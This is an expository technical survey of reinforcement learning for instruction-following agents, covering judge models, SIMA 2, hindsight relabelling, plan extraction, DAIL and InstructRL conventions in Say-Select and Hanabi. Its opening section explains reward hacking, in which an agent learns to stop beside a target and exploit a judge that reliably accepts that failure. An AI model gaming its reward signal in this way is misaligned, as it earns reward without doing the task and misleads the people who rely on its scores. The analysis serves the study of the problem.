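A highly accurate judge can still give a large share of its rewards to failures when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge rewards 98% of successes and 2% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 5% of episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, the judge rewards 490 of the 500 successes and 190 of the 9,500 failures, so 28% of the rewarded episodes are failures.

If the agent succeeds in 0.5% of episodes, the same judge rewards 49 successes and 199 failures, and just 20% of the rewarded episodes are real. In general, when the agent succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures, the real share of rewarded episodes is

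p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

When instructions are hard, the agent's success rate p starts near zero, so the judge's errors matter most early in training. The judge's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures is a poor guide to how reliable it is at this stage.

The harm these errors do depends on whether they are random. If the judge accepts every failure with probability 2% and every success with probability 98%, a policy with success rate p earns 0.02 + 0.96p on average. This still rises with p, so the errors slow learning without changing which policy is best. Suppose instead that the accepted 2% of failures are all episodes in which the agent stops beside the red ball without touching it, and that the judge accepts this every time. A policy that always stops short then earns 1 per episode, more than the 0.98 earned by a policy that always succeeds, so training favours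 stopping short. As the agent stops short more often, the share of failures that the judge accepts climbs from 2% towards 100%, and an error rate measured at the start no longer applies.

AGILE has a partial defence because the judge keeps training on the agent's latest states and can learn to reject a trick the agent has found. But discarding the highest-scoring states from its training data protects failures that score highly as well as real successes. The judge's accuracy still peaked at 99.5% in the block world, but that world was small and the judge could see all of it.

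### A pretrained model as task-setter and judge

AGILE needs a new collection of examples for each new world. A large model already trained on images, video and text might be able to judge whether an agent followed an instruction without such examples. SIMA Team (2025) tried this in *SIMA 2* with Gemini, Google's multimodal model. The SIMA 2 agent, successor to the game-playing agent SIMA, is itself a fine-tuned version of a small Gemini model. It receives an instruction and video frames from the game, and outputs keyboard and mouse commands.

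The agent learned first from recordings of human players and then from reward. In the reward stage, people in randomly chosen game situations suggested tasks, and each task had a program to check it. In most commercial games, such a program can't read the game's internal state, so SIMA Team's automatic evaluations check for signs on the screen, such as the text of a pop-up message. SIMA Team had to make these tests stricter than those for the first SIMA. Where possible, the text must now stay on screen for several seconds, and some tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. These rules make it less likely that an agent will be counted as successful when it passes through the right menu by accident.

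SIMA Team excluded two games from all this training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where it tested the agent on 50 kinds of task from an existing benchmark. SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor by over 10% in each game. In Minecraft it completed tasks of 26 kinds, compared with two for the first SIMA. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft, on smaller sets of tasks. SIMA Team warns against comparing these results directly with the agent's, because people often ran out of time, while the agent often explored badly. Part of the agent's advantage in Minecraft may also come from Gemini's prior knowledge of the game, which is widely discussed.

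The agent then practised in ASKA without human demonstrations or hand-written rewards. In the full version of this procedure, one Gemini model proposes an instruction that the agent should be able to carry out in its current situation. After the agent tries it, a separate Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using written criteria that cover both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers had adjusted the criteria until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

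To measure improvement, SIMA Team first ran the procedure on a fixed set of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At the start, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. All these scores came from the same Gemini judge whose scores had trained the agent, so some of the rise could reflect behaviour that the judge overrates. The criteria also penalise unnecessary actions, so the agent could outscore people without completing more tasks.

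The better evidence comes from the game ASKA, where a person instructed the agent step by step through the game's sequence of technologies. The version trained on its own experience got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This result doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring, but it is a demonstration in one game and gives no success rate. SIMA Team also ran the training procedure in photorealistic worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes. After practice in urban scenes, the agent scored higher on most of the tasks in natural landscapes it had not trained in, but Gemini again assigned the scores.

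### Giving an episode a different instruction

Most early attempts fail, and a judge that returns 0 for all of them gives the agent little to learn from. Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn something from these episodes by assigning a recorded episode the goal the agent actually reached, as Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoachSI*. Suppose an agent told to "go to the red ball" walks into the blue box and earns −1. The system stores the same images and moves a second time with the instruction "go to the blue box", and this copy earns 1.

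The method must find an instruction that fits what the agent did. In a world like BabyAI's, a program could do this by comparing the final state with the instruction grammar. For robots and realistic scenes, Tao and colleagues cite two earlier systems, DIAL and SOAR, that use vision-language models to write the new labels. A mistaken label has much the same effect as a mistaken judge, since it rewards the agent for the wrong response to an instruction.

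Relabelling also favours instructions that the agent can satisfy by accident. A wandering agent will bump into boxes but will almost never stack three of them in order, so it gets almost no practice with the instruction to do so. Relabelled episodes also contain actions that the agent chose in response to the original instruction. Q-learning can use these episodes because it can learn from actions that another policy chose. A standard policy gradient update assumes that the current policy chose the actions under the stated instruction, so relabelled episodes need a correction or a different learning method.

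Human recordings have a related weakness. Many of SIMA 2's demonstrations came from people who played freely and described their actions afterwards. SIMA Team notes that these descriptions did not cause the behaviour. The team therefore also recorded pairs of people, one giving live instructions and the other playing, so that the words always came before the actions.

### Breaking long instructions into steps

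An instruction with several parts makes success rarer still, because the agent must get everything right before the judge returns any reward. Splitting the instruction into steps helps if something can check each one. In *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments*, Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues did this with a system called IGOR. A language model turns the instruction into a list of subtasks, which the agent receives one at a time. A separate program checks whether the agent has completed the current subtask and, if so, gives a reward of 1 and moves on to the next. The policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes the current subtask as input alongside the observation. However, someone has to define the subtasks and write the checks.

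Its successor, SuperIgor, does without those checks. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*. A language model with 14 billion parameters builds a shared vocabulary of subtasks from the training instructions. It then proposes which subtasks must come before others and uses these guesses to write up to 20 alternative plans for an instruction. The agent receives one step at a time and uses a "done" action to move to the next. It earns a reward only after completing the whole plan.

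With so little feedback, the order of training matters. The agent begins with plans that contain a single subtask. Once its success rate on a subtask passes a threshold, the system marks that subtask as mastered and adds plans with at most one unmastered subtask. After this stage, the system runs the agent many times on each plan and trains the language model to prefer plans that worked over plans that didn't. The cycle then repeats.

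Volovikova and colleagues tested SuperIgor in CrafText, a world of gathering and crafting modelled on Minecraft. Its goals overlap. Making a furnace, for example, requires a wooden pickaxe and stone, which other goals also need. An agent could therefore score well by following one general routine regardless of the instruction. To prevent this, an episode passes the final check only if the agent achieves everything the instruction asks for and triggers no extra achievements. The table gives success rates on training instructions, with ranges covering different stages and variants of training.

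| Agent | Single goals | Combined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning baselines | 10–19% | 8% |
| SuperIgor | 34–44% | 21% |
| Same training method with human-written plans | 56–65% | 43% |

SuperIgor clearly beats the baselines, but it still fails most of the time, even on instructions from training. On new combinations of familiar goals, it succeeded in 12–17% of episodes. Its main advantage comes from combining structured plans with the gradual curriculum. After one cycle on single goals, the full system reached 35% success, compared with 6% without the step that works out which subtasks depend on others and 8% without the curriculum. Training the language model on the agent's results added less, raising success after the second cycle from 39% to 45%. Even with human-written plans, the agent mastered 14 subtasks over 10 billion steps with the curriculum and only 5 without it.

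Tao and colleagues' CoachSI addresses robot policies that can perform the individual steps of a task but get stuck between them. They studied two pretrained policies in simulated kitchens, one of them a VLA. Both usually succeeded at single skills such as opening a cabinet (79% and 86% of the time). On longer tasks they often stalled, and 97% of attempts to continue from a stalled state made no progress within the next 320 steps. Replacing the full instruction with the correct next step made completing the next subgoal 4.6 times as likely, but the starting rate was so low that this was a gain of only 10.5 percentage points. Rewording the original instruction had no clear effect, and naming the wrong step lowered success on the whole task.

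In CoachSI, a vision-language model acts as a coach, using the robot's camera images to pick the next step from a list prepared for the task. The policy still chooses every movement. The system keeps the successful episodes and replaces all the coach's instructions with the original instruction, which is hindsight relabelling applied to successes. An episode that the robot completed by following "pick up the croissant and put it in the pan" and then "turn on the burner" becomes an example of carrying out the full request to warm the croissant. The researchers fine-tuned one of the two policies on these relabelled episodes and tested it on 18 tasks in kitchens it had not encountered.

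| Version of the policy | Success on the 18 tasks |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 47.4% |
| Pretrained, with the coach at run time | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes, without relabelling | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes, with relabelling | 59.3% |

Without relabelling, coached practice was no better than the robot's own successes. The 59.3% result used a coach that received a text description of the scene from the simulator. With a coach that received only camera images, the result was 56.8%. Using the coach during the test reduced success because it interrupted some episodes that the policy would have completed alone.

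Tao and colleagues emphasise that CoachSI needs no reward model. It still relies on the simulator to determine which episodes succeeded, and a real kitchen has no such built-in test. The agent is trained to imitate the successful episodes instead of to maximise a reward. The fine-tuning data covered the same 18 tasks as the evaluation, so the results concern familiar tasks in new rooms.

### Telling similar instructions apart

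A correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn which instruction the reward belongs to. With a fixed amount of training data, the problem grows with the number of instructions, because each one has fewer examples. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *DAIL*, using a grid with ten possible destinations. The instructions were numbers, each assigned at random to a destination, and the training data always consisted of 1,024 recorded episodes of random movement. A standard algorithm for learning from recordings did well with fewer than 16 instructions, but its success fell sharply as the number rose towards 512. Doubling the network's size did not solve the problem.

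Xie and colleagues call this task ambiguity, although each number had exactly one destination. With 512 instructions, there were only about two episodes for each, and nothing in the numbers indicated when several meant the same place. The experiment therefore shows how scarce evidence makes instructions hard to distinguish, but it doesn't test vague wording such as "put it over there".

DAIL has two features meant to extract more from each recording. The first replaces the usual Q-value with a full distribution of possible returns. Suppose an action returns 0.5 every time under one instruction, and either 0 or 1 with equal chance under another. The Q-value is 0.5 in both cases, so a network that predicts only the average can treat the two instructions as the same, while one that predicts the distribution has to separate them. DAIL still chooses the action with the highest average return,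 so the extra detail can help only through what the network learns about the instructions.

Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this choice. With M different tasks and an allowed failure probability η, they show that a number of samples proportional to

log(3M²/η) / (gap)²

is enough to tell the tasks apart. The gap is a difference between average returns for ordinary Q-values, and a distance between whole distributions for DAIL. Both results grow with M in the same way, so any advantage has to come from a larger gap or a smaller constant. Both are also amounts that suffice, and comparing them doesn't prove that the ordinary method needs more.

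The second part of DAIL matches recordings to instructions. One network turns the whole sequence of observations and actions into a vector, and another does the same for the instruction. Training makes the two vectors similar for true pairs and dissimilar when the instruction comes from elsewhere in the data. AGILE's judge also learns to separate matching from mismatched pairs, but DAIL uses the comparison to shape how the network represents instructions, not to produce the reward.

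On BabyAI tasks that differed from the training data, DAIL succeeded in 81.7% of episodes overall. The best alternative, an imitation method, reached 74.1%, and the standard algorithm from the grid experiment reached 72.6%. Nearly all methods could open the right door, so the gain there was negligible. The gain was largest for placing one object next to another, where DAIL reached 49.1% and the best alternative 27.6%. That task names two objects, which gives the agent more ways to confuse instructions, but it also requires longer sequences of actions. The overall scores don't separate these two difficulties.

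### Acting without a reward for the instruction

An agent trained in advance can also be given an instruction that has no reward defined for it. *RLZero* (2024) describes a method with three stages, called imagine, project and imitate. A video generation model first produces a short clip of what the instruction describes, such as a walking figure giving a kick. The system then searches for the agent's own observations that best match the frames of the clip. Finally, a pretrained model that covers a wide range of behaviours infers which of them would reproduce that sequence. The agent can then act without further training on the new task.

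In tests with a simulated two-legged walker, this method had a win rate of 91.4% against a baseline trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A faster version, which skipped the video and mapped the sentence directly to a behaviour, had a win rate of 65.7%. The video therefore seems to carry useful detail that the faster version loses, at least for this walker.

The method uses a video model in place of the judge, and the video model also makes errors. *RLZero* reports that the small video model used in its experiments struggled with complex behaviours and was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Matching could also fail when the body in the video differed from the agent's. If the video shows the wrong movement, the agent may imitate it accurately but fail to follow the instruction, and no reward signal will correct the error.

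## Instructions that select a convention: InstructRL and the Say-Select game

In InstructRL, the instruction selects one of many equally good ways to play a cooperative game. The choice matters because partners score well only if both play the same way.

### Signalling games and conventions

A convention is one of several equally rewarding ways for partners to coordinate, and it works only if both use it. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service used to cut off calls after a few minutes. To reconnect, one person had to redial while the other waited, because both got a busy signal if they redialled at once. In Oberlin the original caller redialled, but the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

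Lewis also described a simple model of communication, the signalling game. A sender knows which of several states the world is in and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each state has one right action, and both players want the receiver to take it. Suppose the states are rain and sun, the signals are a red flag and a green flag, and the receiver decides whether to carry an umbrella. Red can mean rain and green can mean sun, or the reverse. Both codes work perfectly, and both are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The game also has equilibria in which the signals convey nothing. If the sender always raises the red flag, the receiver may as well ignore it, and if the receiver ignores the flags, the sender gains nothing by using them differently.

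Five signals can be matched one-to-one with five states in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and each of these codes gives the same maximum average reward. For example, if both players swap the meanings of signals 2 and 4 in a working code, the receiver still takes the same actions in the same states. More training can't help select a particular code, because training only increases the reward, which is already at its maximum for all 120.

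The code that two learning agents settle on depends on chance. Suppose the signals are numbers, and early in training the receiver hears "2" and happens to take action 4 when that is the right action. The receiver becomes slightly more likely to respond to "2" with action 4, so the sender is more likely to be rewarded for saying "2" the next time action 4 is right. Each success reinforces the pairing. In another run with a different random seed, the agents may settle on a different code.

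Self-play, which tests an agent with a copy of itself, can't detect this problem because the copy uses the same code. Cross-play pairs the agent with a partner from another training run. If each run picked one of the 120 codes at random, two runs would have the same code in one of 120 pairings, and on average one signal in five would have the same meaning in both.

A human partner also comes from outside the training run, but people bring expectations. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a solution that people tend to choose without communicating, because it stands out. If the signals are the numbers 1 to 5 and the actions are picking up balls numbered 1 to 5, matching the numbers is an obvious focal point, but the reward does not favour it.

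### The rules of Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh turned this into a game called Say-Select, with players named Alice and Bob and five numbered balls. At the start, a random number of the balls have a value of +1 and the rest have −1. Alice can see the values and Bob can't. Each turn has three steps:

1. Alice says a number from 1 to 5.
2. Bob picks up one ball or quits.
3. If Bob picks up a ball, both players receive its value, and the ball goes back on the table with a value of −1.

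The game ends only when Bob quits. Suppose balls 1 and 5 are worth +1. Alice says "1", Bob picks up ball 1, and they earn a point. Alice then says "5", Bob picks up ball 5, and they earn another. Every ball is now worth −1. Alice says "5" again, and Bob quits with a total of 2.

Alice has to say a number on every turn, so she has five messages for six meanings, one for each ball and one for "stop". She can signal "stop" by repeating a number. Once Bob has picked up ball 5, it is worth −1, so Alice has no reason to ask for it again and Bob can treat a second "5" as a request to stop. To recognize the repeat, Bob needs Alice's last two numbers, which Hu and Sadigh include in his observation. Alice observes the values of all the balls and Bob's previous action.

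A scrambled code, in which "1" means ball 3 and "5" means ball 2, earns just as much if a repeated number still means "stop". The game therefore has at least 120 optimal pairs of policies, plus others in which the meaning of a number depends on the number before it. Hu and Sadigh show that two runs of ordinary Q-learning produced policies for Bob that respond differently to the same pairs of numbers, although both are optimal in self-play. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning led to various codes in this game, whereas people prefer to match the numbers.

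### From a sentence to a prior policy

If people have played a game often enough, an agent can learn their convention from their recorded moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) pulls a game-playing search towards a human-like reference policy. However, most games have no large record of human play. Another approach trains an agent with many different partners so that it can adapt to any of them. Hu and Sadigh object that in Say-Select such an agent would still need many games to work out which code a person was using, and the person might be changing codes at the same time.

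InstructRL replaces the human records with a language model and an instruction. Together they produce a prior policy, a set of action probabilities that biases the learner towards certain actions. In Say-Select, Bob's instruction is "I should select the same number as my partner".

A short program puts the situation into words. If Alice has just said 3, the program writes the instruction, adds "My partner selected 3", and ends with the unfinished sentence "So I should select". It also names each action, using "1" to "5" for the balls and "0" for quitting. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, then scores each of the six names by how well that name continues the text.

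The softmax function, which Branavan and colleagues' Windows agent also used, turns these scores into probabilities p(a | o, l). The number β, which is 1 in this experiment, multiplies every score first and controls how strongly differences between scores affect the probabilities. The model should give most of the probability to "3". The prompt leaves out Alice's previous number, so the prior is the same whether she has just said 3 for the first time or repeated it.

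### Adding the prior to Q-learning

In the Q-learning version of the method, called instructQ, Bob keeps a table of Q-values, with one row for each observation and one column for each action. Instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value, instructQ picks the one with the highest value of

Q(o, a) + λ log p(a | o, l)

The regularisation weight λ sets how strongly the prior influences the learner. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the extra term lowers the score of every action that isn't certain under the prior, and it lowers the scores of unlikely actions most.

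After Bob takes action a, receives reward r and makes a new observation o′, the algorithm moves his Q-value towards a new target:

Q(o, a) ← r + γ Q(o′, a′)

where a′ is the action with the highest Q(o′, a′) + λ log p(a′ | o′, l).

The prior affects the target only through the choice of a′. The target uses the game's own reward r and the Q-value of a′ without the extra term, so the Q-table estimates how many points Bob will earn, not how well he obeys the instruction. Hu and Sadigh mention an alternative that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy departs from the prior. Penalties from later turns would then affect the value of earlier actions. InstructQ instead applies the prior separately to each decision, so its influence doesn't accumulate across turns.

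Only Bob learns with the prior. Alice uses ordinary Q-learning without an instruction, so she has to discover how Bob responds to her numbers. During training, each of Bob's moves has a 15% chance of being random, which lets him find out what rewards other actions bring.

Hu and Sadigh also describe instructPPO, which adds the prior to PPO, the policy gradient method that GLAM uses. It measures the difference between policy and prior with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

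KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a | o) log [π(a | o) / p(a | o, l)]

This is 0 when the two agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to actions that are unlikely under the prior. If R is the return, the policy should maximise

J = E[R] − λ KL(π ‖ p)

The paper prints a plus sign before the divergence term in this objective, which would reward the policy for moving away from the instruction. The paper's training loss correctly penalises the divergence by adding it to a quantity that the algorithm minimises.

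The two versions of the method are closely related. For a single decision with fixed Q-values, the policy that best trades reward against divergence is

π(a | o) = p(a | o, l) · exp(Q(o, a)/λ) / Σ p(a′ | o, l) · exp(Q(o, a′)/λ)

The most likely action under this policy is the one with the highest Q + λ log p, which is the action that instructQ picks. Unlike instructQ, this policy also gives the other actions some probability.

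### A worked example

Hu and Sadigh set λ to 0.25 in Say-Select. As a made-up example, suppose Alice says "3" and the prior gives probability 0.6 to ball 3 and 0.08 to each of the other five actions, including quitting. The extra term is 0.25 × log 0.6 ≈ −0.13 for ball 3 and 0.25 × log 0.08 ≈ −0.63 for each other action, so ball 3 has an advantage of about 0.50 points from the prior.

| Situation | Action | Q-value | λ log p | Total |
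|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice says "3" for the first time, before any learning | Ball 3 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| | Any other action | 0 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Alice repeats "3", after learning | Ball 3 | −1 | −0.13 | −1.13 |
| | Quit | 0 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

At the start, all the Q-values are equal and the prior breaks the tie. Bob usually picks the ball with the number he hears, so Alice learns that he picks up ball 3 when she says "3". She starts naming balls worth +1. This raises the Q-values for picking the matching balls, so the reward now supports the convention too.

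When Alice repeats a number, the prior still favours the matching ball, because the language model's input did not include the repetition. Bob's Q-table has a separate row for the pair "3, 3", where he learns that choosing ball 3 now loses a point. The prior's pull of 0.50 is too weak to offset that loss, so he learns to quit. Each update moves a Q-value 2% of the way to its target, so if the target is −1 every time, a Q-value that starts at 0 falls below −0.50 after about 35 updates.

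The balance depends on the language model's confidence as well as on λ. With λ at 0.25, the pull reaches one point when the prior makes the matching ball about 55 times as likely as quitting. Above that ratio, Bob would no longer settle on quitting straight away, because the pull would outweigh the point he would lose on one more bad ball. A more confident language model could therefore do worse in this game unless the researchers lowered λ or β.

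### Results, and a partner with a different code

With instructQ, Alice and Bob reached the intuitive policies in all ten training runs. Alice named a ball worth +1 as long as there was one and otherwise repeated her last number. Bob picked the ball she named and quit when she repeated herself. Ten runs are enough to show that this was not chance, because even one match would have been unlikely if each run had produced one of the 120 codes at random.

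Srivastava and colleagues later used InstructRL as a comparison in their work on agents that write their own rules. InstructRL again reached the number-matching policy and learned about as fast as ordinary Q-learning, which did not reach that policy. Sadigh co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested an instruction that was wrong about the partner. They fixed the speaker, who plays Alice's part, to a random code in which "1" might mean ball 3. The reward and the prior now favour different balls. The intended ball earns a point and the one matching the message usually loses a point. This difference is larger than the prior's pull of 0.50, so Bob should eventually learn the speaker's code. He did learn it despite the misleading instruction, but more slowly than an ordinary Q-learner, and the delay was greater at higher values of λ.

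### A game built for the method

One can fairly object that this test is too easy. Hu and Sadigh themselves call the game "purposely designed", and the instruction nearly states the solution. A programmer could influence Bob in the same way without a language model by adding 0.5 to the score of the ball whose number Alice says. The programmer could even write Bob's whole policy in two lines, without any learning.

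Hu and Sadigh present Say-Select as a proof of concept. They argue that people often agree on conventions by talking, and that a policy is easier to work with if it can be summarized in a sentence. They also point out that the game separates choosing a convention from exploration, the problem that much earlier work on language in reinforcement learning tried to solve. Ordinary Q-learning easily finds an optimal policy in Say-Select, but it cannot identify which optimal policy a person would expect.

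The instruction is also incomplete, because it doesn't mention quitting. Hu and Sadigh report that a language model with about 6 billion parameters can't work out when to quit, but no model could have done so in this set-up, since the prompt shows only Alice's latest number. Bob learned when to quit from reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a rough, incomplete preference can select one convention, and that the agent can learn the rest from reward without losing points.

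Say-Select can't show whether a language model helps when the instruction is less directly linked to the actions, because turning "the same number" and "3" into a preference for "3" requires almost no understanding of the game. Hu and Sadigh's harder test is the card game Hanabi, where the instruction describes how to respond to a partner's hints. The method also requires every action to be described in words. Hu and Sadigh acknowledge that this rules out many robotics problems, where an action may be a set of joint angles.

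### Regularisation as a way to choose an equilibrium

A regularisation term pulls a policy towards some reference. Researchers often add one to encourage exploration or keep training stable. In Say-Select, it serves to select an equilibrium, and several papers from 2026 study this use directly.

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from DAIL, applies the idea to groups of language models that solve problems together. Such a group can fail because its members follow different conventions, for example when one divides up the task and another treats it as a debate. *DICE* adds an entropy bonus to each agent's reward, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a prior that gives every action the same probability. The weight on the bonus, called the temperature, plays the same role as λ.

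Their simplest example has two players who each choose L or R. They earn 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and 0 if they differ. Without the bonus, the game has three equilibria, in which both choose L, both choose R, or both mix L and R in an unstable balance. At a temperature of about 0.261, the last two disappear and only the equilibrium near L remains. The bonus also makes the players' choices slightly random. Solving the game's equations at that temperature gives each player a 97.5% chance of choosing L and an average payoff of about 0.95 instead of 1. Payoffs fall further as the temperature rises.

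Xie and colleagues distinguish this from the entropy bonus in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a single agent usually has one best policy and the bonus mainly encourages exploration. With several agents, the bonus can change the number of equilibria. They prove that the equilibrium is unique when the temperature is high enough relative to how strongly the agents affect one another. They could estimate that condition directly only in a small experiment with a lightweight decision layer. For their large reasoning and planning benchmarks they relied on indirect signs of stability, so those results don't confirm that the theory explains the reported gains.

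*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) reaches a related result for games with a potential function, which is one function that rises whenever a player improves their own payoff. Regularisation gives this function a single peak, so the regularised game has only one equilibrium. The paper also derives how this equilibrium relates to those of the original game.

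An entropy bonus works in the DICE example because L gives a higher reward than R. It can't determine which convention the players adopt when the rewards are equal. Suppose matching on R also gives a reward of 1. The table shows the stable equilibria when both players follow the formula for the best trade-off between reward and divergence.

| Prior probability of L | λ | Stable outcome | Average payoff |
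|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | Both choose L 98% of the time, or both choose R 98% of the time | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.6 | Both choose at random | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.25 | Both choose L 99.8% of the time | 0.995 |

With an even prior, a small λ leaves both conventions in place and a large λ destroys both. A prior that favours L removes R with almost no loss in performance. The 88% comes from the same ratio as in the Say-Select example, 0.6 to 0.08. So when conventions are equally good, the prior needs to favour one of them, and in InstructRL the instruction provides that preference.

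Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested whether choosing the reference policy can steer training to a particular equilibrium. The experiments used two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, including Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. At equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from 0 to 1/3 without changing the game's value. With a uniform reference, training settled on a bluffing rate of 0.183, close to that of the most random equilibrium. When Leal started the reference at an equilibrium with a chosen bluffing rate, training ended within 0.006 of that rate on average. Across five games, the average error was 0.007. A further check showed that the result depended on the reference, not on the policy's starting point.

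The steering had limits. In one game, a request for 0.32 ended near 0.186, which was an equilibrium but not the requested one. A fixed reference that was not itself an equilibrium also steered the policy, but left it exploitable, and the players could gain a total of 0.08 to 0.25 by switching to their best replies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* gives a bound on this kind of gain. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policies are approximate equilibria, and the possible gain from deviating is at most λ times a constant.

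Leal's results support the idea behind InstructRL, but they come from zero-sum games, where a player can mix two equilibrium strategies and still have an equilibrium strategy. Mixing two codes in Say-Select would make Bob pick wrong balls. InstructRL's prior is also not an equilibrium, since it never learns to quit, which makes it more like the fixed references that left Leal's policies exploitable. InstructQ avoids this problem in Say-Select because it always takes the action with the highest total score, so the prior lowers Bob's reward only if it changes which action that is. At λ = 0.25, it does so only when the actions are nearly tied.

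## InstructRL in Hanabi, and adding or removing the instruction after training

Hu and Sadigh's harder test of InstructRL is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint.

### The game and its two hint conventions

Two-player Hanabi uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5, so a red 2 is playable only after a red 1. Each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own.

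On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one for each discard. A third wrong play ends the game with a score of 0. Otherwise the game continues until the deck runs out, and the score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25.

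Because tokens are scarce, experienced players agree on what a hint means beyond its literal content. In the colour convention, a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The rank convention swaps the two meanings.

Suppose nobody has played a card yet and your partner holds a blue 1 and a red 5. Under the colour convention, you hint "blue". Your partner learns only the colour but infers that the card must be playable, and plays it. To protect the 5, which has no second copy, you hint "5". A partner using the rank convention would take that hint as a request and wrongly play the 5. Three such mistakes reduce the score to 0.

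### The set-up

Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. The colour instruction is to play the cards whose colour the partner names, and otherwise to consider hinting a colour. The rank instruction swaps "colour" and "rank".

The language model was the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.5. Its prompt contained the instruction, a description of the partner's last action, and a question such as whether to play the card at position B. An action scored 1 if the model was more likely to answer yes than no, and 0 otherwise. The prompt left out the rules, the partner's hand and the cards already on the table, so the resulting prior policy could give only rough guidance. The researchers computed all the answers before training began.

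They rounded the model's probabilities to 0 or 1 to remove irrelevant preferences. For example, after a rank hint about the cards at positions A and C, the model gave a 4% chance of "yes" to playing the card at B and less than 0.01% to playing other cards that the hint had not mentioned, and both round to 0.

The prior has much less influence in Hanabi than in Say-Select. In instructQ, the Q-learning version of the method, an approved action is about 2.7 times as likely under the prior as a rejected one, so the prior adds λ, the regularisation weight, more to its score. λ starts at 0.15, which is small compared with the one point earned by a successful play. Hu and Sadigh halved λ after every 50,000 of the 250,000 training batches, leaving it below 0.01 in the final stage. If the convention survives to the end of training, it must be because both players already use it and the game's reward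 now supports it.

Training also started from a policy produced by off-belief learning. This policy plays a card only when the known facts show it is safe, uses colour and rank hints about equally, and has no special conventions. Starting there saved computing time and gave neither type of hint an initial advantage. It also led separate training runs to similar policies, which affects how to interpret the scores.

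### Scores and hint use

The table shows each method's average scores over three training runs. Cross-play pairs agents from different runs of the same method. The baselines, ordinary Q-learning and PPO, had the same starting policy and settings but no prior.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
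| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

Following an instruction lowered the score by at most about 0.2 points, so an instruction can move the agents to a chosen convention without making them play noticeably worse. These scores can't show that the instruction gets separate runs to agree, because in Hanabi the shared starting policy had already done that. Even ordinary Q-learning did well in cross-play, unlike in Say-Select, where separate runs produced different codes.

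To check that the convention had changed, Hu and Sadigh recorded how agents responded to each kind of hint in 1,000 games. The Q-learning agent used both colour and rank hints to mark playable cards, while the instructed agents strongly favoured the type named in their instruction. Since an agent might give colour hints and then play unrelated cards, they also checked what each agent knew about the cards it played. All the agents knew something about the card at least 98% of the time, and the instructed agents relied much more on the kind of information named in their instruction.

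All the agents also concentrated on hinting and playing the newest card in the hand, although neither instruction mentions this. The instruction therefore determined only part of the convention, and the rest came from training.

### Errors in the prior

Hu and Sadigh compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of a short rule-based program that applied the instruction literally. With the final wording, the two agreed on every question. This makes the prior trustworthy, but the program could therefore have replaced the language model, as in Say-Select. The language model let someone write a sentence instead of code, though the researchers still spent some effort tuning the sentence.

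A simpler instruction, which said only to hint a colour "otherwise", led to 113 errors in the colour version and 110 in the rank version, about 3% of the questions. Of the 113, 109 came after a rank hint, when the model's answers often favoured playing a card that should have been left alone. The simpler instruction still produced nearly the same conventions as the original. Agents trained with this flawed prior scored 23.75 (colour) and 23.71 (rank) when paired with agents trained on the original instructions, compared with 23.80 and 23.77 for pairs in which both agents had the original instruction. The Q-learning agent scored only 21.86 with the colour agent and 21.13 with the rank agent.

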